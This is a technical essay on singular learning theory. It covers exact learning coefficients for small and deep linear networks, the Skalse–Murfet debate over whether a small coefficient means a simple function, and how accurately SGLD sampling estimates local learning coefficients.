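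For the repeated-weight networks, the polynomial has degree $4D$ in the two weights, which is 124 at depth 5 with $p=2$. That case took 220 seconds, 154 of them to expand the polynomial. The expansion was quicker than the algorithm in ten of the twelve finished cases, but it took most of the time in the two slowest.

### Why the method stops at two weights

Collins notes that with three or more variables, the corresponding theorem needs substitutions with fractional powers, such as $y+x^{1/2}$. For that case, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no algorithm that avoids a full resolution of singularities, the general but very computationally intensive procedure behind Hironaka's theorem.

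Algorithms exist for computing the complex version of the threshold, but the real and complex values can differ. For $x^2+y^2+z^2$, $\lambda$ is 3/2 and the complex threshold is 1. Both $-3/2$ and $-1$ are roots of the Bernstein–Sato polynomial, which these algorithms compute. The root closest to zero gives the complex threshold, but nobody knows a general rule for picking out the real one. In a larger network, the method therefore applies only when all but two weights are frozen. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues propose using such cases to check sampling estimates.

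The algorithm also computes the learning coefficient only at the origin, so finding the global value can require further runs. Where the polynomial's zeros form a smooth curve, the local learning coefficient is $1/k$ if the polynomial contains the curve's equation as a factor to the power $k$. This leaves finitely many other zeros, and one can shift each to the origin and apply the algorithm there. The published version requires the polynomial to have rational coefficients, and shifting an irrational point to the origin can make them irrational.

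If both off-diagonal entries of $W$ change sign, a network with $p=2$ and two layers computes the zero function at $\theta_1=\theta_2=2$ as well as at the origin. At this second point, $W$ is 4 times the matrix with rows $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The loss gap grows quadratically in every direction there, so the local coefficient is 1. The local coefficient at the origin is still 1/4, which is smaller, so the global coefficient remains 1/4.

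## A polynomial model meant to make a complicated function count as simple

Cubing a single weight lets a modeller choose which of two solutions gets the smaller $\lambda$. Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, uses the same kind of freedom to argue that the theory cannot explain why neural networks generalise. A network that fits its training data can usually also fit random labels on the test data, so it can represent many functions that fit the training data but fail elsewhere. Training still tends to find functions that generalise, which suggests a bias towards simple ones. A preference for small $\lambda$ would explain this bias only if solutions with small $\lambda$ were also simple, and no theorem guarantees that.

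The example is a model with 15 weights:

$$f(x,\theta)=\theta_1+\theta_2\theta_3\,x+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6\,x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}\,x^3+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}\,x^4 .$$

The model produces every polynomial of degree at most four. The functions $1$, $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $x^4$ all fit the only data point, $y=1$ at $x=1$. According to Skalse, $x^4$ has the smallest $\lambda$ because more directions in weight space leave it unchanged, so learning favors a complicated function over a simple one.

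### Recomputing the example

If every training input is 1, the loss gap is $K=\tfrac12(f(1,\theta)-1)^2$. The derivative of $f(1,\theta)$ with respect to $\theta_1$ is 1 at every weight setting, so $u=f(1,\theta)-1$ can replace $\theta_1$ as a coordinate. That leaves $K=\tfrac12u^2$, and every fit has $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=1$. (The first version of the example used the point $(0,0)$. There $K=\tfrac12\theta_1^2$, and all fits tie again.)

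All perfect fits still have the same learning coefficient when we add training inputs. The prior density of a product of weights diverges at most logarithmically at zero, so the joint prior density of the five coefficients has only logarithmic peaks. With $k$ distinct inputs, up to five, a good fit has to meet $k$ independent conditions on the coefficients. The share of the prior that meets them to within $\delta$ scales as $\delta^k$ times logarithmic factors. Every perfect fit therefore has $\lambda=k/2$, whichever inputs we choose.

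When the inputs are spread over an interval, the data eventually determine the function. The five coefficients depend on separate weights, and each contributes 1/2, as a single slope does, for a total of $\lambda=5/2$. Only the multiplicity $m$ changes, because a product of $L$ weights adds $L-1$ to it when the product's true value is 0 and nothing when it is 1.

| True function | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Prior share near the constant 1, relative to the share near this function |
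| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1$ | 5/2 | 11 | 1 |
| $x$ | 5/2 | 10 | 5 |
| $x^2$ | 5/2 | 9 | 14 |
| $x^3$ | 5/2 | 8 | 29 |
| $x^4$ | 5/2 | 7 | 51 |

*Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) gives a rule of Lin's that we can use to check these values. The rule uses the higher-dimensional version of the Newton polygon and applies when the functions that must vanish are all products of powers. For the constant 1, the five functions are $\theta_1-1$ and the four products. Their exponents are five points in 15 dimensions and span a 4-dimensional face. The diagonal meets this face where every coordinate is $1/5$, so Lin's threshold is 5 and $\lambda=5/2$. The multiplicity is the codimension of the face, $15-4=11$. For $x^4$, the last product minus 1 serves as a single coordinate and four of its weights become idle, so the face gains four dimensions and $m=15-8=7$.

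Counting free directions does not fully capture the effect of the product of five weights. If the product has to equal 1, four directions are free. If it has to equal 0, setting $\theta_{11}=0$ also leaves four weights free, but the set of solutions crosses itself wherever more than one factor is zero, and these crossings give the constant its larger multiplicity.

The last column of the table gives the preference at a finite precision. Every weight has a uniform prior between $-2$ and 2, and "near" means that each coefficient is within 0.01 of its target. In the comparison of 1 with $x^4$, the factors for the middle three coefficients cancel, and $\theta_1$ is as likely to be near 0 as near 1. The ratio is the probability that a product of five weights is near 0, 9.6%, divided by the probability that it is near 1, 0.19%. One noisy data point at $(1,1)$ hardly changes this ratio, because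 both functions fit it. So even in the original setting, the posterior puts about 51 times as much mass near the constant. With a uniform prior from $-10$ to 10, the ratio is still about 5.

A polynomial with five plain coefficients has $\lambda=5/2$ for every true function, so the leading term of its expected error is $5/(2n)$, the same as for this model with redundant weights. Skalse, however, also expects the model with redundant weights to generalise worse than one without them.

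The example is supposed to extend to 500,000 weights and 50,000 data points. If the pattern continues, with one more factor at each degree, 499,500 weights give only 999 coefficients. At most one such polynomial can then fit 50,000 data points with distinct inputs perfectly, so the learner has no alternative perfect fits to choose between. A model of this kind would need about 1.25 billion weights to have more coefficients than data points.

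### Repairing it with powers

Powers can do what separate factors can't. Give each coefficient a single weight and write the coefficient of $x^k$ as $\theta_k^{p_k}$, with every $p_k$ odd so that all polynomials of degree four remain available. A coefficient whose true value is 0 contributes $1/(2p_k)$ to $\lambda$, and one whose true value is 1 contributes $1/2$. When we subtract the total for $x^4$ from the total for the constant 1, everything cancels except

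$$\lambda(1)-\lambda(x^4)=\frac{1}{2p_4}-\frac{1}{2p_0}.$$

| Powers for $1,x,x^2,x^3,x^4$ | $\lambda$ if the truth is 1 | $\lambda$ if the truth is $x^4$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 | 1.34 | 0.89 |

The row with rising powers is the most similar to the 15-weight model, and it gives the constant function a lower learning coefficient than $x^4$. A high power makes it easy to leave a coefficient at zero, so putting more factors on the high-degree terms discourages the learner from using them. To make $x^4$ look simple, the model needs the high powers on the low-degree terms.

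This table compares two different true functions. It gives the learner's error if the truth is 1 and if the truth is $x^4$, but it doesn't describe a choice between them, since spread-out data settle that question. Nor can any choice of powers make $\lambda$ decide between 1 and $x^4$ on data that both fit. The two functions agree only at $x=1$ and $x=-1$. With data at both points, $K$ behaves like

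$$(c_0+c_2+c_4-1)^2+(c_1+c_3)^2,$$

where $c_k$ is the coefficient of $x^k$. The first square contributes 1/2 for either function, because one of the even coefficients is not zero and its weight can move the sum. The second square involves only odd coefficients, which are zero in both functions.

The same two data points allow a preference between the constant 1 and $1-x+x^3$ if we keep the even coefficients as plain weights and write $c_1=u^3$ and $c_3=v^3$. At the constant, $u=v=0$, and the share of the prior with $|u^3+v^3|<\delta$ is of order $\delta^{2/3}$. This adds 1/3 to the learning coefficient, giving a total of $\lambda=5/6$. The even fits $x^2$ and $x^4$ have the same value. At $1-x+x^3$, neither $u$ nor $v$ is zero, so the second square contributes 1/2 and $\lambda=1$.

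If we instead write $c_1=u^3-1$ and $c_3=v^3+1$, the flat point moves. The polynomial $1-x+x^3$ then has $\lambda=5/6$, and the constant has $\lambda=1$. At a million data points, the posterior mass near the more complicated function exceeds the mass near the constant by a factor of order $n^{1/6}=10$, although the set of polynomials and the data have not changed. This supports the general claim that a learner can satisfy all the assumptions of singular learning theory and still favor the worse guess.

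### What the two sides dispute

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory, replied in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Murfet was unsure which function in the 15-weight model had the smaller coefficient, but accepted that a model with the intended ordering could be built. Like Lau and colleagues, Murfet distinguished $\lambda$ from Kolmogorov complexity, and described it as how hard it is to refine a nearly correct weight setting.

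Reducing the loss gap from below $1/n$ to below $1/(n+1)$ takes about $\lambda/n$ nats of extra information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Murfet contrasts this with the idea that the posterior concentrates on solutions that occupy large regions of weight space. The total prior volume of a region affects only the constant term of the free energy.

Skalse agreed, and told another commenter that it is "a type error to describe a function as having low RLCT", since the value depends on the architecture. Skalse objected to using $\lambda$ as evidence about generalisation, which two expository essays had encouraged. One of them presented complex singularities, simpler functions and better generalisation as equivalent.

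Murfet then separated two puzzles. The first is how a model with more weights than data points can generalise at all. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to resolving it, apart from gaps such as the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about. Murfet said the existing results are far from an answer to this, and Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism. Murfet also conceded that some readers had come to believe the theory had settled the second puzzle.

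They still disagree about what to study next. Murfet considers the link between $\lambda$ and error progress, because it turns the second puzzle into the question of why networks have small coefficients on natural data. Skalse would rather directly study how much of weight space each function occupies. In the 15-weight model the constant occupies more, as the ratio of 51 shows.

One premise of the criticism is that the theory "abstracts away from both the prior and the parameter-function map". Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that the RLCT is a function of the data distribution, the prior and the map from weights to distributions, and that the polynomial example itself relies on this dependence. He is right about the map, as the table of powers shows. The prior matters much less, because any prior that is positive at the solution gives the same $\lambda$.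 But a weaker form of the criticism still holds. The theorems apply to every analytic map, so we can't know which functions count as simple under a particular map until someone computes the coefficients.

Another part of the criticism is that the posterior may not gather at the points where valleys of low loss cross. For the product $\theta_2\theta_3$, it eventually does, but slowly. Suppose the product's true value is 0 and the data fix it to within 0.001, which takes roughly a million data points. With the flat prior used above, about 36% of the remaining mass has both weights within 0.1 of the crossing. This share rises to 63% at a precision of one in a million, which takes something like a trillion data points.

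### Whether small coefficients go with simple functions in real networks

Liam Carroll, who wrote one of the two essays, called the polynomial example "quite pathological" and expected a reasonable correlation between $\lambda$ and Kolmogorov complexity in practice. Skalse agreed on both points and added that the correlation has to come from extra assumptions about neural networks.

Carroll's evidence was a small network whose posterior puts more probability on a solution with one active unit than on one with two. Another commenter sketched a more general argument that if a network has more hidden units than the true function needs, the spare units can duplicate others or contribute nothing, and this freedom lowers $\lambda$. The exact values for two tanh units are consistent with this, rising from 2/3 for the zero function to 5/4 for $\tanh(x)$ and 2 for a function that needs two different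 units.

That supports the correlation if "simple" means "needs few units", but the number of units a function needs also depends on the architecture. Skalse made a related reply, that the argument assumes small networks are a good match for the processes that generate real data. This assumption is plausible, but it is about the world, so no computation of $\lambda$ can establish it. Murfet and colleagues had predicted that $\lambda$ should rise as the true function becomes more complicated "relative to the supposed model", and the polynomial with falling powers shows how much their prediction depends on that qualification.

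Another reply said that the polynomial model has only global symmetries, which are the same at every weight setting, whereas the interesting degeneracies of neural networks exist only at some settings. For instance, when two neighbouring linear pieces of a ReLU network line up, the boundary between them can slide without changing the function. The distinction is useful, but the 15-weight model doesn't fit neatly into either category. The solutions of $\theta_2\theta_3=c$ form a hyperbola for every nonzero $c$ and two crossing lines for $c=0$, and this local change produces the differences in multiplicity.

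Skalse offers a rival explanation for the simplicity of trained networks. Random weights produce a function of Kolmogorov complexity $C$ with probability very roughly $2^{-C}$, and gradient descent behaves much like drawing random weights until some fit the data. A commenter pointed out that an upper bound of that form holds for any architecture with a short description, including polynomial fits that generalise badly. The bound does not determine how much probability an architecture gives to the simple functions that people find useful, which is what would set neural networks apart. So neither account yet derives the bias of neural networks from their architecture.

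### Later replies

Murfet later made a more limited claim in an interview with Daniel Filan (2024), *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If we know the local learning coefficients of two solutions, we can predict which one the Bayesian posterior prefers, and then test whether gradient descent prefers it too. Murfet trusts such predictions more when the solutions are close together in weight space, because the choice between distant ones depends on the whole course of training. In one toy model, gradient descent seemed to follow the posterior, though Murfet added that the constant term of the free energy was not negligible at the sample sizes in those experiments. With a single data point, the polynomial model's preference for the constant function comes entirely from that term.

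Two papers from 2025 connect $\lambda$ to description length. The minimum description length principle scores a model by how short an encoding of the data it allows. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* extends this principle to singular models, and the leading complexity term is again $\lambda\log n$. The sender and receiver must agree on the model beforehand, so this term still depends on the architecture. *Programs as Singularities* assigns a local coefficient to the code of a Turing machine, and two programs that compute the same function can have different coefficients. A symbol that can be misread without changing the output adds nothing to the coefficient, so a longer program that tolerates errors may have a smaller $\lambda$ than a shorter one that doesn't.

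*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) addresses the complaint about infinite data. It derives an error bound for Bayesian learning in neural networks by connecting singular learning theory with algorithmic information theory, the field that Kolmogorov complexity comes from. Its stated motivation is that Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian learning over all programs, does not need unlimited data.

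Other critics have taken the same complaint further. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that the theory is exact for large enough $n$, but warns that the error at realistic sample sizes could be exponentially large in the number of weights. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* uses the example of the zero function in a network of 128 tanh units, with one input and no biases. It gives the limiting coefficient as 64 and argues that observing this value would take an astronomical amount of data.

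The value of 64 is wrong because it is only the local coefficient where the output weights are zero and the input weights all differ in size. For 128 units, the exact formula of Aoyagi and Watanabe gives $260/46$, or about 5.65, so no amount of data would bring the coefficient up to 64. The essay's claim that exact coefficients can describe a network poorly at ordinary sample sizes is better supported, and the tanh network with 100 units was an earlier example of this.

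## Whether sampling recovers the exact coefficients

For architectures without an exact formula, the standard way to estimate the local learning coefficient is the sampling method that Lau and colleagues presented at the AISTATS conference in 2025. We can judge how reliable the method is by comparing its estimates with the exact values for architectures where those are known.

### How the estimator works

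Let $w^*$ be a weight setting at a minimum of the loss, and let $K_n(w)$ be the average training loss at $w$ minus the average training loss at $w^*$. The method has three steps:

1. Starting from $w^*$, repeatedly update the weights by

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla K_n(w)+\gamma\,(w-w^*)\Big]+\text{noise},\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\log n}.$$

   The noise is Gaussian with variance $\eta$ in each weight, and a random batch of data supplies the gradient.

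2. Discard the early part of the run, until the loss has stopped rising.
3. Average $K_n$ over the remaining steps and multiply by $n\beta$. The result is the estimate $\hat\lambda$.

This sampler is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). With small steps and a long enough run, it visits weights with a density proportional to $e^{-n\beta K_n(w)-\gamma\|w-w^*\|^2/2}$. The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how high $K_n$ rises during the walk, and the $\gamma$ term pulls the walk back towards $w^*$.

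The volume law explains why this gives $\lambda$. Suppose $m=1$, there is no pull, and the true loss gap $K$ replaces $K_n$. If the share of weights with $K<\varepsilon$ is $c\,\varepsilon^\lambda$, then the values of $K$ have a density proportional to $K^{\lambda-1}$. The sampler multiplies this density by $e^{-n\beta K}$, which gives a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$. Multiplying the mean by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$, whatever the value of $c$.

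With $\beta=1$, typical samples would have a loss gap of about $\lambda/n$, a scale at which noise in the data changes the shape of the loss landscape. Setting $\beta=1/\log n$ raises the gap to about $\lambda\log n/n$. Watanabe proved in 2013 that the estimate is then unbiased in the limit of large $n$, if sampling stays inside a bounded neighbourhood of the solution. The pull towards $w^*$ only discourages samples from leaving such a neighbourhood, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that it leaves the coefficient unchanged for suitable $\gamma$.

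### Tests on deep linear networks

Lau and colleagues tested the method on random deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the exact global coefficient:

| Weights (order of magnitude) | Layers | Widths | Data points | Sampling steps | Networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | $10^5$ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | $10^5$ | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | $10^6$ | 50,000 | 100 |
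| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | $10^6$ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | $10^6$ | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | $10^6$ | 50,000 | 54 |

Each matrix had randomly drawn weights and a 50% chance of having its rank reduced. On logarithmic axes, the estimates follow the exact values at all six sizes, even when the sampler starts from weights found by gradient descent instead of the true weights. Some runs diverged and produced no estimate.

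The formula gives the smallest local coefficient, but the sampler starts from a random perfect fit, so the two values can differ even if the sampler is perfect. For example, if one of ten $100\times100$ matrices has rank 50 and the others are invertible, the local coefficient is 5,000, since the invertible matrices only change coordinates. Aoyagi's formula gives 4,437.5. A perfect sampler's estimate would therefore appear 13% too high, which is hard to see on axes that span several powers of ten.

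*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) had earlier reported the same kind of test, along with one on a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. SGLD's estimates for that network almost exactly matched those from a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step. Both samplers started from the same weights and used the same step size, so both could have explored too little. The agreement shows that random batches add little error, but not that either estimate is right. Furman and Lau say that accuracy for nonlinear networks will remain an open question until exact values are known for more of them.

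The few nonlinear cases with known coefficients are a reason for caution. For the ReLU network described earlier, whose coefficient is 8, sampling gave an estimate of 0.555, although with a different sampler.

Both papers give the same tuning advice. If the steps are too small or the run is too short, the sampler does not spread out fully and the estimate is too low. If the steps are too large, the estimate is too high or the run diverges. As a check, they compute how often a standard correction for numerical error would accept the sampler's steps, and aim for 90% to 95%. (Their printed instructions reverse the two adjustments: a low acceptance rate calls for a smaller step, and a high one allows a larger step.)

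### Exact values at a chosen weight setting

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) removes the mismatch between local and global values. Its benchmark uses results of Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi to find the exact local coefficient at any perfect fit of a deep linear network whose layers all have the same width.

The local coefficient at a perfect fit depends only on the ranks of the matrices and of all products of consecutive matrices, because two perfect fits with the same ranks differ by an invertible change of basis in each layer. The ranks also determine which pieces of the set of perfect fits pass through it. The local coefficient is half the codimension of the largest such piece.

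The $4\times4$ zero map can be written as a product $BA$ of two $4\times4$ matrices. Its perfect fits form five pieces, in which $A$ has rank at most $s$ and $B$ has rank at most $4-s$, for $s$ from 0 to 4. Counting conditions as before gives codimensions of 16, 13, 12, 13 and 16. At a point where $A=0$ and $B$ is invertible, only the $s=0$ piece is present, and the local coefficient is 8. Where $A=0$ and $B$ has rank 3, the $s=1$ piece is also present, and the coefficient falls to 6.5. Where both matrices are zero, all five pieces meet, and the coefficient is 6, the global value.

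Hitchcock and Hoogland choose the weights in two ways. "Special" weights give every matrix and every partial product the same rank as the true map, so the local coefficient equals the global one. "Generic" weights have randomly chosen ranks and are usually less degenerate. The special tests go up to about 100 million weights, but the generic tests stop at about 10,000 because the number of pieces to check grows too quickly.

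SGLD was compared with four other samplers. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD adapt the step size separately for each weight, like the optimizers they are named after. SGHMC and SGNHT add momentum.

At special weights, every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but many SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between runs. In the larger networks, they also more often ranked two networks correctly by $\lambda$. This advantage was unclear at 100,000 weights, clearest at 10 million and smaller at 100 million.

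The results changed when Hitchcock and Hoogland tested the same small architectures at both generic and special weights. SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic weights but too low at special ones. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD gave estimates that were systematically too high at generic weights, which Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain. SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall in these small networks. Each sampler used the step size that gave it the best average accuracy against the exact values. Someone studying a network whose exact coefficient is unknown cannot tune the step size this way, and can expect larger errors.

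RMSPropSGLD has a practical advantage for such networks because it fails visibly when its step size is too large, with huge estimates and spikes in the loss. In a four-layer language model, Hitchcock and Hoogland saw the same behaviour from RMSPropSGLD, while SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values without obvious warning.

No one has proved that any of these samplers works here. The usual convergence theorems for SGLD require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance from the solution. The loss of a linear network with $L$ matrices is a polynomial of degree $2L$, which violates this condition when $L$ is 2 or more.

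Hitchcock and Hoogland also warn that deep linear networks do not show the full range of degeneracy. At a typical perfect fit, a sampler can estimate $\lambda$ correctly by settling into ordinary quadratic minima, which are much easier to sample than the flat minimum of $w^{62}$.

### Where the estimates fail

The networks with repeated weights have such flat bottoms. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues compared SGLD estimates with their exact values. For networks with squares as activation, they found:

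| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact $\lambda$ | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.107 | 0.050 | 0.024 |
| Estimate | 0.677 | 0.154 | 0.038 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Shortfall | 9.7% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 72.0% | 75.2% |

The exact coefficient falls by a factor of 31 between depths 1 and 5, but the estimate falls by a factor of more than 100. The estimate can also rank architectures in the wrong order. At depth 2, changing the activation from cubes to fourth powers lowers the exact value from 0.188 to 0.150, but raises the estimate from 0.081 to 0.093.

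Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used $\gamma=1$, a step size of $10^{-5}$ and five runs of 10,000 steps throughout. They note that SGLD is known to be sensitive to these choices. The runs seem to have been too short. Near the origin of a deep network, the gradient is practically zero, so only the noise moves the weights. Over a whole run, the noise typically moves each weight about $\sqrt{10{,}000\times10^{-5}}\approx0.32$.

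A network with a single repeated weight and $K=w^{62}$, which has the same degree as the network at depth 5, shows how far the weights need to move. With a million data points, $n\beta K$ reaches 1 only when $|w|$ is about 0.83. Weights close to that size contribute nearly all of the average that defines $\hat\lambda$, and a run that starts at zero seldom reaches them.

The usual check on the loss would not reveal the problem, because at $w=0.3$ the loss gap is below $10^{-32}$ and the loss looks as flat as if the sampler had settled. An acceptance rate close to 100% would at least suggest trying larger steps.

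Longer runs would not remove the whole error, because the pull towards $w^*$ also lowers the estimate. Integration by parts shows that under perfect sampling

$$62\,n\beta\,\mathbb E[w^{62}]+\gamma\,\mathbb E[w^2]=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\lambda=\frac{1-\gamma\,\mathbb E[w^2]}{62}.$$

The exact value is $1/62$. With $\gamma=1$ and a million data points, $\mathbb E[w^2]$ is about 0.21, and the estimate is 21% too low. With $\gamma=0.1$, the error is about 2%. The larger error is therefore evidence against using the same $\gamma$ for every depth, rather than against the estimator's formula. It also shows that the estimator's success on deep linear networks does not carry over to flatter landscapes without new tuning.

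### Comparing architectures by sampling

Even perfect sampling can give different estimates for architectures whose exact coefficients are equal. At finite $n$, the expected estimate is roughly $\lambda-(m-1)/\log(n\beta)$, so a larger multiplicity $m$ lowers it. A slope of zero has $\lambda=1/2$ whether it is written as one weight or as a product of two or three. With flat priors between $-2$ and 2, a million data points and the average loss in place of the sample loss, perfect sampling gives estimates of 0.50, 0.43 and 0.38 for these three cases, which would wrongly suggest that depth lowers the coefficient.

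A true function close to a degenerate one causes a similar error. If the true slope is 0.01 and the model is $w^3$, the exact coefficient is 1/2. With ten thousand data points and a flat prior, perfect sampling gives about 0.2, which is much closer to 1/6, the coefficient for a slope of zero.

The range of the inputs can also affect an estimate without affecting the learning coefficient. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports estimates below the theoretical values for inputs restricted to intervals ranging from $[-0.5,0.5]$ to $[-1,1]$. It concludes that models on restricted domains can be more singular than expected. But for an analytic model, the exact learning coefficient is the same on every interval. Halving the interval makes an error in the coefficient of $x^3$ contribute 64 times less to the loss, so the learner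 needs 64 times as much data to detect it. For such a model, the low estimates are more likely due to a finite sample or poor sampling.

Lau and colleagues say that the sampler needs to be tuned for each model size. But when they compared training runs of an image classifier, ResNet18, they kept the settings fixed so that the estimates would be comparable. They could not check the absolute values, and they recommend comparing models that differ in one factor, such as the batch size. Fixed settings are reasonable within one architecture, where the errors may be similar. Across architectures, they can produce errors of very different sizes, as in the networks with repeated weights. It is safer to tune the sampler separately for each architecture and check that the estimate hardly changes with longer runs, a smaller $\gamma$ or more data.

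*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) compares estimates of the learning coefficient for one task across networks of several widths. The networks have quadratic activations, and all of them eventually generalise. The final estimate grows in proportion to the width, as the paper's theory predicts. According to the paper, the wider networks are therefore not simply the small network plus redundant units, because adding such units should leave the coefficient unchanged.

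That inference is doubtful because redundant units can also raise the coefficient, as they do in the tanh network that computes the zero function. When that network's output weights are zero and its input weights all differ in size, the local coefficient grows in proportion to the width.

The estimate also depends on the weights at which it is made. With 100 units, even an exact estimate at those weights would be ten times the global coefficient. An accurate estimate at a single perfect fit therefore gives only an upper bound on the global value. Two architectures can have different estimates for the same function only because training stopped at a more degenerate solution in one than in the other.
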